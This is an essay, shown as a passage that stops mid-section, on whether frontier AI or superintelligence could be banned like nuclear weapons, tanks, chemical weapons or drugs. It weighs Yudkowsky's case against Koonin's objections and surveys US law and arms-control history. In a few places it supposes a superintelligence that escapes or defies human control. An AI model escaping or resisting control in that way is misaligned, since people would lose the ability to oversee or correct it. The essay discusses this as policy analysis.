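# Can Frontier AI Be Prohibited Like Weapons, Drugs and Vice?

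## The argument from banned goods to banned AI

A ban on advanced AI would forbid people and companies to build AI systems above a certain level of ability. Supporters usually defend it by pointing to dangerous things that the law already keeps out of private hands. In the everyday form of the argument, they point out that private persons may not build atomic bombs, and that almost nobody objects to this rule because it doesn't burden ordinary people. They conclude that the law can also forbid private persons to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

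Legislators in two countries proposed such bans in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses support it, but the government opposes it, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which faces "long odds" in Congress according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares its maximum sentence of 20 years to the existing penalties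 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Three kinds of law, and what they would apply to

People use the word "ban" for different kinds of law. A prohibition forbids making, holding or selling something and punishes those who do. From 1920 to 1933 the United States prohibited the making and selling of alcohol as a beverage. Licensing forbids an activity except to those who hold a permit and meet its conditions. *Can a technology really be stopped?* gives the example of hairdressers, whom every American state licenses. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban. Reservation to the state forbids something to private persons but lets the government keep it, as the nuclear powers do with nuclear weapons. Some people favor this approach for AI too. A forum post,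 *Should we nationalize AI development*, suggests that the US government bar private companies from working on sufficiently large models, then set up an agency to do the work and hire the people who lost their jobs because of the ban.

These differences already complicate the everyday argument. An American citizen may not build an atomic bomb, but the American government has thousands, so the standard example is a reservation rather than a prohibition. Uranium enrichment, the other common example, is a case of licensing. According to the supplement, private companies may not enrich uranium "without government oversight", which implies that they may do so with it. A ban on anyone building superintelligence, governments included, would go further than either example. The nearest precedent is the treaty in which most states renounced nuclear weapons, but it left a few states with arsenals.

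Four more terms recur throughout the debate. The rule of law is government by public, clear and stable rules that people can know in advance and that also bind officials. A posted speed limit is an example if it applies to the police too. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in operating systems and browsers, was at the frontier in April 2026, but newer models have since overtaken it. Superintelligence would be more capable than today's frontier AI, and nobody has built it. It would have to surpass humans at many kinds of task, so a pocket calculator does not qualify, even though it beats every human at arithmetic. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. It is counted in arithmetic operations,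 so a law can set a numerical threshold and cover, for example, every training run above 10^26 operations.

### Yudkowsky's case for a ban by law

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the legal side of the comparison in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026). He starts from the fact that every law ultimately rests on force, which bothers him because he has libertarian sympathies. Someone who does not pay his taxes gets a fine, someone who does not pay the fine goes to jail, and someone who breaks out of jail may get shot. He argues that this differs from banditry because the force in a well-run state is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a short list of sources (the country, state, county and city) whose rules even people of limited intelligence can learn, and people who keep to the rules never face it. He does not think this makes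 a law good, since a law that takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest is predictable but unjust. He claims only that people can arrange their lives around such force, and that most of them recognise how it differs from banditry.

A ban on superintelligence would be another rule of the same sort. Yudkowsky's institute has drafted such a ban as a treaty, which would confine the expensive specialised chips that train and run large AI systems to a limited number of data centres and let them operate only under international supervision.

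He then argues that the rule has to hold everywhere, because how widely a rule should apply depends on whom the product can hurt. If it endangers only customers who know what they are buying, the matter is between them and the company. If it may harm bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for treaties. He puts superintelligence in this last group, because a data centre in Iceland would do as much damage as one next door.

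The economics of the industry lead Yudkowsky to the same conclusion. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut his laboratory down, its owner would replace him; if the owner closed it, the researchers would go elsewhere; and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. Closing one coal-fired power station makes the air a little cleaner for good, but in Yudkowsky's view, stopping 5 per cent of AI research only delays the same catastrophe slightly.

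ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* reaches the same conclusion from a lobbying perspective. It argues that a plan that stops only American companies cannot prevent superintelligence, since Chinese firms such as Alibaba pursue it openly. But one commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought he had dismissed local measures too quickly. The commenter argued that closing the leading laboratory might gain months, which would be useful if someone used them to pass wider laws, and that a ban in one country makes it easier for the next to follow. The two positions are close, since the commenter describes a way to reach a worldwide ban and Yudkowsky describes what that ban has to do once it exists.

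Finally, Yudkowsky argues that the ban would place little burden on nearly all people. It would forbid them to spend billions of dollars on smuggling chips and building an illegal data centre, which he calls "a very small addition to the list of things they must not do". The supplement to his book adds that few people keep dozens of top-grade AI chips in the garage, that today's chatbots could stay, and that most users would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often. Some object that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce such a rule. Yudkowsky answers that some people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that they were wrong for at least some decades.

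Yudkowsky's moral distinction relies on lawful force being "predictable and avoidable", which is not true everywhere. A Russian commenter wrote that legislators in Russia draft laws so that everyone breaks them. He said the fraud statute is loose enough to catch almost any business, and the authorities then pick whom to charge. Where this is so, a citizen cannot avoid lawful force by behaving well, and the distinction is weaker. But the commenter also noted that such a state may still be able to enforce a ban. When Russia's internet regulator failed to block VPNs (services that hide what a user does online) by technical means, the government ordered companies to cut off customers who used them, and the companies began to comply. The absence of the rule of law therefore weakens the claim that a ban would be gentle more than the claim that it would be effective.

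A deeper difficulty with the "small addition" is that it measures a ban by how many people would have to change their behaviour, and most bans look light by that measure. A law against heroin does not require people who do not want heroin to change what they do. Whether it works depends on the few who do want it, the people who sell it to them, and how much money passes between them.

### The reply from profit and from verification

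Another commenter under the post made this objection briefly and without evidence. He agreed that lawful force differs from lawless force but doubted that it helps much here, because "unlike nukes, ai has massive commercial incentives". He argued that coercion scales badly to something global and lucrative that any well-funded actor with enough compute can attempt, and that the companies that profit have every financial reason to evade it.

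Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, knows the nuclear side of the comparison from serving as Under Secretary for Science in the US Department of Energy. His *Regulating AI Development* (2026) distinguishes regulating the use of AI from regulating the development of ever more capable systems. Governments already regulate its use in hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, but Koonin finds three structural constraints on regulating its development.

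Koonin starts with verification. Making a nuclear weapon requires enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials. Satellites, seismometers and air samples can detect the signs, and inspectors can visit the sites. Biological weapons are harder to detect but still leave traces. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a state that vaccinates its own population before an attack reveals its plans. Koonin ranks AI as the hardest to verify. A data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that handles advertising, and from outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks like running a weather forecast. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and the methods are in the open literature.

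A model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is well short of the frontier, whereas the ban Yudkowsky describes is aimed at projects costing billions. An inspector may also be able to measure a difference "in degree" if it is large enough. Koonin's point is a strong objection to banning capable AI in general but a weaker one to banning only the largest projects, though it gains force if the same abilities become cheaper to develop.

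Under the constraint he calls self-interest, states keep agreements only when they have to give up little to do so. Koonin's chief example is climate policy, where the results of the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements have fallen far short of their stated aims. The temptation to defect would be greater with AI, because states would be forgoing military power as well as money. Open societies would comply where others could see it, while closed ones would be free to cheat, so the treaty would restrain the rivals of the states that most worried its drafters.

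Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, expects the same states to do the opposite. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no government has an interest in anyone building something nobody can control, and that superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would act for itself. Which of the two is right depends on what governments believe they would be getting. If they expect a weapon that obeys them, Koonin's account of their behaviour is the better guide. If they come to expect a hazard that threatens its owner as much as anyone, they would lose little by accepting a ban, and by Koonin's own rule they would comply.

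The remaining constraint Koonin identifies is AI's benefits. Nuclear weapons have one main use, mass destruction, and most states gave up little by forgoing them. A government that restrains AI development asks its citizens to go without faster drug discovery, better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and more accurate weather forecasts. Oncologists, farmers, teachers and programmers would then oppose the restraint, and Koonin thinks they are too many and too vocal for any administration to resist indefinitely. He grants that AI has domestic opponents, but they complain about data centres' energy needs and about AI in policing, hiring and the media, and hardly ever question whether the country should stay at the frontier.

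Yudkowsky and Soares give two answers in the supplement. Nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone, and a narrow ban could still allow supervised medical AI. Since a tool that reads X-rays need not be a step towards superintelligence, this exception covers much of Koonin's list, but not all of it. They concede that people would miss out on new developments from systems smarter than today's and not yet dangerous, but say that society is mostly not clamouring for them. That may change once enough people have tried them.

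Koonin accepts that capable AI will arrive. He would harden infrastructure against attack, fund research into what goes on inside AI models, keep the United States in front, and have laboratories keep records open to a government body. He would also pursue international agreements on a few narrow uses of AI, such as designing biological or chemical weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear arms. He thinks prohibition has a chance in these cases because the harmful use is distinct from the useful ones and few people would miss it. He doesn't object to prohibition in itself, but he doubts that it can work on something people want.

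### The critics' argument, step by step

Put together, and with one or two links that neither Koonin nor the commenter spells out, the critics' argument is this:

1. Bans on tanks and nuclear material hold because private holders would gain little from having such goods.
2. Where a banned good does pay, as drugs, drink and gambling do, people go on supplying it.
3. Frontier AI pays.
4. Network effects (a product's becoming more valuable to each user as more people use it) and cheap copying strengthen both the incentive to supply AI and the difficulty of stopping it.
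5. So the precedents of tanks and nuclear material do not transfer to frontier AI.

Hardly anyone disputes that there is money to be made from frontier AI. Yudkowsky mentions that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, had become the world's most valuable company at $4.5 trillion because customers wanted more chips than it could sell. His side can answer that nobody would make money from superintelligence, since the buyers would be dead. But people act on the returns they expect, and a builder who thinks the danger is exaggerated will still expect to make a fortune. The premise that frontier AI is lucrative therefore still holds for the people a ban would have to deter.

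The opening premise is more open to attack because it makes a causal claim. Koonin, whose conclusion the critics share, instead attributes the relative success of nuclear controls to enrichment plants being big and leaving traces. If that is right, AI's profits matter less than whether anyone can hide a very large data centre. A second difficulty comes from the supplement. Cheap nuclear energy would be useful and presumably profitable, yet private companies may not enrich uranium as they please. Yudkowsky and Soares even complain that American regulation essentially destroyed the country's nuclear power industry. They may be wrong about the cause of the decline, but if they are right, regulation held down a profitable nuclear activity.

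On copying, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes the critics' case that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its spread, its safeguards are cheap to remove, and governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge behind it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to take existing systems out of circulation. It is less of a problem for a ban on building stronger ones, because someone who copies a model gets only its existing capabilities and still needs the compute and skill to go further.

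Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that tanks and uranium are poor precedents for AI, not that a ban is impossible. Supporters of a ban would lose their favourite evidence and need better examples, preferably activities that governments stopped even though they made people rich.

### Enacting, enforcing and maintaining a ban

Much of the disagreement arises because some people are asking whether a legislature would pass a ban, others whether the authorities could enforce it, and others whether it would last. *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference between passing a ban and enforcing it with American export rules, which for a time made it illegal to send strong encryption software abroad but did not stop the software from getting there. The discussion distinguishes a law that makes it illegal in the United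 States to try to build human-level AI from a situation in which nobody anywhere does it, including intelligence agencies. ControlAI's draft of the British bill, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, states its purpose as "to achieve and maintain the effective prevention" of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Parliament could pass the bill without achieving or maintaining that prevention.

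Critics point out that frontier AI makes money and is gaining users. Both facts make a ban harder to enact, because companies with large revenues and voters with useful tools can pressure legislators. The critics' point that people keep supplying drugs and alcohol has little bearing on enactment, since legislatures banned both despite the demand. Private ownership is another obstacle. Governments made the early atomic bombs, so reserving them to the state took nothing away from private owners. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that AI is growing up in private companies, according to Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), and she thought this partly explained why governments are squeamish about regulating it.

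Supporters see a different obstacle. The supplement argues that people do not yet understand the threat and would act if they did. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post was less hopeful, because states have tended to restrain a dangerous technology only after it frightened them. The test-ban treaty of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the gassing of Halabja in 1988 helped bring about the convention against chemical weapons. With superintelligence, the event that frightens states might leave them no chance to respond.

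The supply of drugs, drink and gambling bears on whether an AI ban could be enforced, as do the ease of copying and Koonin's doubts about verification. The supporters' own reasoning also raises the standard that enforcement must meet. A drug law that halves consumption has achieved something, even if dealers remain on every corner. By Yudkowsky's argument, a ban on superintelligence that stops half the projects achieves almost nothing beyond a delay, because one success anywhere is enough for catastrophe. He therefore needs a precedent for a ban that almost nobody evades. In his favour, the ban would target very large industrial projects rather than packets in people's pockets, and only a handful of organisations could attempt one.

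Whether a ban could last depends mainly on how much benefit people forgo, and on whether that grows while the ban is in force. Koonin calls sustained restraint "probably unsustainable" for this reason. But not all supporters ask for a permanent ban. The public call that Browne signed with more than 800 others would lift the prohibition once the public consents and scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the eighty years since the first atomic bomb, a span of twenty US presidential terms, as its yardstick and suggests that an equally long respite from superintelligence "might well be enough".

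## What the laws on tanks and nuclear material forbid

The critics' first premise is that bans on tanks and nuclear material hold because private owners would gain little from having them. But American law, the usual example, bans neither outright. A private person can buy a tank, including one with a working cannon if they file the right paperwork, and electricity companies own the uranium in their reactors. Only the government may own atomic weapons, and a complete ban on private ownership is unusual even among weapons.

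### Tanks

The National Firearms Act of 1934 (NFA) covers machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and "destructive devices", but has no entry for tanks. *What Are "Firearms" Under the NFA?*, a handbook chapter from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, lists what counts as a destructive device. The list includes bombs, grenades, mines, any weapon with a bore wider than half an inch, except shotguns suited to sport, and any projectile that holds more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive. The main gun of a modern tank has a bore of nearly five inches, so the gun and each of its explosive shells are destructive devices, but the hull, tracks and engine are not.

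Someone who wants a tank with a working gun has to apply to the ATF, send photographs and fingerprints, pass a background check and pay a $200 tax. The bureau enters the gun in a central register, and the buyer may take possession only after the bureau approves the application. Keeping an unregistered gun of this kind is a crime. Congress set the tax at $200 in 1934 because a machine gun then cost about that much and it wanted to "discourage or eliminate transactions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025). Congress has never raised the tax, which would be close to $5,000 today if it had kept pace with prices. The Daily Dot once found a battle tank for sale online at $250,000, with ten projectiles and a live 120-millimetre cannon registered as a destructive device, and the tax on the cannon would have been less than 0.1% of that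 price.

Owners who only want to drive their tank can avoid most of these requirements. According to the Michigan news site The Gander, Tracy Morris, an ATF spokesperson in Detroit, confirmed that civilians in the state may own a "demilitarized" tank. If the cannon still works, the owner has to register it.

American law comes closer to prohibiting a tank's machine gun than any other part of the tank, including its cannon. Since 19 May 1986, federal law has forbidden private persons to own newly made machine guns, although guns registered before that date can still be transferred. The police and the armed forces can still buy new ones, so the law reserves new machine guns to the state.

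The government stopped enforcing part of this system in 2026. Congress had based the registration rules on its power to tax, and in 2025 it cut the tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled guns and a few other items, while keeping it for machine guns and destructive devices. Seven organisations, a would-be buyer and 15 states argued in court that without a tax Congress had no power to demand registration. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in May, the ATF said that every other requirement remained in force. A federal judge in Texas sided with the challengers in August. Richer (2026) reports in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* that the government declined to appeal and in October stopped enforcing the registration rules on the untaxed items for everyone, though the ruling covered only the parties to the case. The Act still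 applies in full to tank guns and mortars, according to a press release from the ATF (2026).

This episode gives the critics some support. Applications to make or buy the items that Congress freed from the tax rose from about 120,000 in 2017 to 810,000 in 2025, according to the ATF's figures in the Federal Register. Congress relaxed controls on goods that hundreds of thousands of people wanted and kept them on goods that far fewer wanted, though the same law covered both and the same agency enforced it. But a silencer is far less dangerous than a mortar, so the comparison can't show whether popularity or lower risk made the difference.

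### Nuclear material and nuclear knowledge

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the fissile material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it. Private companies could work for the commission as contractors, but they could not own the material.

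Private firms soon wanted to use nuclear material, because reactors promised cheap electricity. A new Act in 1954, which is still the basic law, let companies build and run power reactors under licence, while the government kept title to the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 Congress let them own the fuel as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now licenses companies to hold fissile material and can license them to enrich uranium. The state monopoly on the material lasted 18 years and ended because private firms expected to profit from it.

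The rule on weapons has not been relaxed in the same way. Section 92 of the Act makes it a crime for any person, inside or outside the United States, to make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon. Since 2004 the minimum sentence has been 25 years and the maximum life, with a fine of up to $2 million. Sanders and Casar compare their superintelligence bill to this law, but the bill is milder, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. But section 92 makes an exception for section 91, which authorises the government to build atomic weapons and deliver them to the armed forces.

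The Act also restricts knowledge. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information about designing atomic weapons or producing fissile material is "restricted data" from the moment it exists until the government decides to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Taken literally, the rule covers a bomb design worked out at home by a physicist who has never worked for the government. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a training method that a private researcher developed alone.

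The government tested the born-secret rule in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge granted a preliminary order against publication. The government dropped the case that autumn after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court decided whether the rule can constitutionally bind a private citizen.

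Both sides can thus cite nuclear law. The critics can point out that the monopoly on fissile material gave way to commercial interest. Supporters of a ban can answer that Congress satisfied that interest without letting anyone have a bomb. Congress could do so because ordinary reactors and bombs use physically different material. Ordinary reactor fuel is less than 5 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, while bomb material is around 90 per cent. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that this line between civil and military programmes makes nuclear controls workable, and that AI has nothing like it. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The paper overstates the nuclear distinction when it says that extracting plutonium from spent fuel has no peaceful purpose, since France does it for its power stations. Even so, a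 regulator can measure enrichment, and nobody has found a comparable measurement that separates the profitable uses of an AI model from the dangerous ones.

### What reserving AI to the state would solve

American law licenses cannon, shells, uranium and plutonium, and reserves new machine guns and atomic weapons for the government. It abolishes none of these goods, which people commonly compare to AI. People who want to treat AI "like nuclear weapons" are therefore asking for a state monopoly, if they mean domestic law.

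Whether a state monopoly would help depends on the danger. It would protect people from a criminal, a terrorist or an ambitious company using a powerful system against them about as well as the monopoly on bombs does, since the state already commands an army and citizens have some ways of holding it to account. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, state ownership doesn't help, because a system that escapes from a national laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. Yudkowsky's argument rests on this second danger, so the domestic law on atomic bombs does little to support it.

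A monopoly might still slow AI development, since a single government project would have no domestic rivals, but competition with other countries could offset this. No American company competed with the government to make nuclear weapons, yet the American stockpile grew from nine warheads in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967 because the government was competing with the Soviet Union.

A government monopoly on AI would also be harder to set up. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by companies in 2023 and two produced by governments. Congress would have to take over a private industry, or shut it down and start again.

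In early 2026, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, raised the question of whether a government can risk leaving the technology in private hands. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "any lawful use" and moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thought the clash followed from Anthropic's own beliefs. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he quoted chief executive Dario Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and asked what would happen if one took it literally.

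Thompson argues that nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do (it can bomb Iran but not North Korea), and that if a private company developed them and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy that company. To the extent that AI becomes equally powerful, he concludes, Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to break it up or remove Amodei. Others reach the same conclusion from the democratic principle that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. Thompson agrees, but says his argument doesn't depend on that principle, because those who have the guns will not tolerate an independent centre of power. He grants that current models are nowhere near rivalling the American military.

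Noah Smith took up the argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* and described the dispute as a power struggle between the corporation and the nation-state. When Anthropic and the White House fell out again in June, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that he was not surprised, since he had already explained why conflict was inevitable.

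Thompson wants the government to have final authority over AI as it keeps advancing, not to ban it. He also favours models that anyone can download, because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. These positions are hard to reconcile, since a state that cannot tolerate one company having weapon-like power would hardly be less worried if everyone with enough chips had it.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military technology, had rejected the nuclear comparison altogether eight months before Thompson's essay. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and most resembles technologies like electricity and the combustion engine, which armies use but nobody thinks of as arms. They add that having even one old, crude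 nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the advantage from AI depends on how good the system is, and the second-best system is still worth a good deal. On this view, the sensible models for AI governance are bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set conditions for the use of products that everyone expects to have.

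If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a company that sells frontier AI resembles a power utility more than a private army, and the state has no more reason to seize it than to seize the grid. But they allow that superintelligence might be different, because whoever built it first could gain a lasting advantage. They call the idea "ambiguous and unproven" and set it aside. Thompson's argument applies only if AI reaches that level, so the two essays contradict each other less than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether AI will keep improving in steps that rivals can match, or whether some advance will give its owner a lead that rivals can't close. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence agree with Thompson that such an advance is coming, but think it will put its owner in as much danger as everyone else.

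### Which weapons governments give up themselves

A ban that binds governments needs precedents from the law of war. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, a law professor and military lawyer, reviews attempts to restrict weapons from the crossbow to the cluster bomb. He calls a weapon "regulation-tolerant" if states have accepted limits on it and "regulation-resistant" if they have refused or ignored them, and he lists six traits that help predict which it will be.

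Effectiveness matters most. Watts finds that states have seldom given up an effective weapon out of humanitarian concern, especially one that can win a war or reach enemies who were previously out of reach. In 1899, when hardly anyone could usefully drop explosives from balloons, states agreed not to do so for five years. France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the agreement's renewal in 1907, and the declaration, though technically still in force, did nothing to restrain bombing in later wars.

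Disruptive weapons, those that can upset an existing military order, are also harder to ban. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, which let a foot soldier kill a mounted nobleman, but armies kept using it. Attempts to ban the submarine, which threatened British supremacy at sea, failed repeatedly. Wide deployment makes a ban harder too, though patient campaigners have had some success against landmines and cluster munitions. Many states have renounced both, but the United States, Russia and China, which invested the most in them, have resisted.

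Other traits make restriction easier. States dislike weapons whose wounds their own doctors cannot treat, such as those from fragments that do not show up on X-rays. Public notoriety also helps. Novelty can help or hinder restriction, since states agreed to early limits on gas but not on nuclear weapons. The blinding laser is the most encouraging case for supporters of an AI ban, because states banned it in the 1990s before anyone had used one in combat. The US Army had at least ten laser systems in development, but they were mainly for disabling optical sensors, so the army gave up little by promising not to blind people with them.

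Watts drew his traits from the same history they explain, so we should expect them to fit it. He also concedes that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh them. Later events are a fairer test. A 2017 United Nations treaty prohibits nuclear weapons, his clearest example of a resistant weapon, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the scheme to weapons that choose their own targets and thought a treaty specific to them unlikely in the near future. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that states still disagree even about what counts as such a weapon.

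Today's frontier AI looks resistant by these standards. It is already in wide use, it threatens to upset the military balance, and a model that finds flaws in other people's software provides the kind of access to hidden weaknesses that states have been least willing to give up. Superintelligence is harder to classify. Nobody has deployed it, which counts towards tolerance. Watts defines the purpose of a weapon as letting one side impose its will on the other, so superintelligence's effectiveness in his sense depends on whether it would obey.

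### Why governments gave up gas

The ban on chemical weapons is the best precedent for a ban that binds states, but scholars disagree about why it succeeded. Some argue that gas was never very useful, so armies lost little by renouncing it. In that case, the precedent will not carry over to anything as valuable as AI. Others argue that people found gas so repellent that a moral taboo developed around it. Campaigners might create the same revulsion against superintelligence if this explanation is right.

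Watts leans towards the first. In the First World War the two sides fired up to 66 million gas shells, which affected more than a million soldiers, but gas did not win the war for either side. It could drift back over the troops who had released it, and it did little more than harass a prepared enemy. A 1925 protocol banned the use of gas in war but not its production, and France and other major powers reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first.

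The timing of the first ban counts against this account. States renounced gas shells in 1899, before their armies had them in any number, so they could not have learned from experience that gas was useless. Richard Price, a political scientist on whose work Watts draws, adds that the declaration banned gas shells even against soldiers, whereas one might expect a rule about an ordinary weapon to protect only civilians. Some historians think the declaration helped restrain both sides for a considerable part of the First World War, but they then used gas on a vast scale. This suggests that the early taboo could delay a government that expected an advantage but could not stop it.

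Gas remained useful to some armies after 1918. Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran. Attackers have often chosen it against less well-equipped opponents, and it works against people without masks. Yet only six of the hundreds of armed conflicts in the twentieth century involved chemical weapons. Many of the others must have offered similar targets, so low military value cannot explain why armies did not use gas in them. Moral revulsion and fear of how other countries would react can. The restraint of the European armies in the Second World War, which Watts calls "still-unexplained", is harder to attribute to these motives because each side also expected the other to retaliate.

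Horror alone does not make a state disarm. Nuclear weapons inspire at least as much horror as gas, yet the governments that own them have kept them. A weapon that merely becomes less useful may disappear from one arsenal and stay in another, as happened with flechettes, small steel darts that a shell scatters by the thousand. Campaigners failed to get them banned in the 1970s. The United States phased them out by the 1980s anyway, probably because cluster munitions worked better, but no rule stopped Israel from continuing to use them.

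Both explanations seem to be needed. Low military value made the great powers willing to sign, and the taboo made the ban a rule for everyone and gave states more to lose by breaking it. The full ban still took until 1993. It followed the gas attacks of the Iran–Iraq war and became possible only when the end of the Cold War made the two superpowers willing to accept inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to make or keep chemical weapons, requires them to destroy their stocks and provides for inspections to check that they comply. Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, calls the result "a taboo reinforced by monitoring institutions". She adds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

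Besides the inspections, one useful lesson for supporters of an AI ban is that gas was a poor weapon partly because soldiers could not control where it went. If governments came to see superintelligence as similarly uncontrollable, it would lose much of the military value that makes a weapon hard to regulate. At present they mostly see AI as something they can direct and need to have, and on that view it is more like the bomb. Unlike gas or the bomb, AI also has many private customers.

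| | Private profit | Civilian use | Visibility | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tanks** | Small, mainly from collectors and paid rides | Very little, and almost none for the gun | High, since a tank is large and heavy | High in land warfare |
| **Fissile material** | Substantial for licensed power companies | Electricity, medicine and research | High for the plants that make it, low for a stolen lump | Very high, because it makes nuclear weapons possible |
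| **Chemical weapons** | Almost none | None for the weapons, though many ingredients have ordinary industrial uses | Mixed, since inspectors can count stockpiles but may miss a small batch | Low against protected troops, higher against people without masks |
| **Frontier AI** | Very large | Very wide, from programming to medicine | Mixed, since data centres are conspicuous but the work inside them is not, and copies of a model are easy to hide | High already, and possibly decisive if it keeps improving and stays under control |

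## Defining what is forbidden

A legislature that wants to punish people for building superintelligence first has to describe it well enough for them to know what to avoid. This is difficult because researchers disagree about how they would recognise it. Plutonium is much easier to ban, because people don't acquire it in quantity by accident and it is a chemical element that a competent laboratory can identify.

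### What the rule of law asks of a ban

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of this duty in *The Morality of Law* (1964), using the story of a well-meaning king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. Fuller concluded that rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, that they should apply only to future acts, and that officials should apply them as written. He didn't expect any legal system to meet all eight requirements perfectly. Yudkowsky's condition that lawful force be predictable and avoidable is a short version of the same list.

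American courts hold that a criminal law violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and is void, if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids or if it is so loose that the police can choose whom to charge. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court threw out an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers could not tell where a locality ended, or which of several going rates was the current one.

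A later case is closer to AI. Congress had lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply this, judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. The Supreme Court tried four times to make the phrase workable before it struck it down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Court said juries can judge whether something a defendant actually did was risky. The problem was having to estimate the risk of an imagined event, and juries would have to do something similar under a ban on whatever might lead to superintelligence.

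Supporters of a ban can point out that courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can study the law in advance and ask the regulator what it means, although courts are stricter when the penalty is prison. The Sherman Act has made "restraint of trade" a crime since 1890. In 1913 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the Act was too vague, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that people's fate often depends on estimating some matter of degree correctly. Executives still go to prison under the Act, but prosecutors now bring criminal charges almost only for practices such as price-fixing and bid-rigging, which judges identified as violations over many decades of cases. Courts could not define superintelligence case by case if, as supporters of a ban believe, the first real violation might kill everyone.

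### How drug laws chased the chemists

Legislators have struggled for more than forty years to define the drugs they want to ban. A traditional drug law names molecules, but buyers care about the effect. A chemist who can change a few atoms and keep the effect can sell the new molecule legally until the legislature bans it too. An AI law that names a particular technique or model size would give developers the same opportunity.

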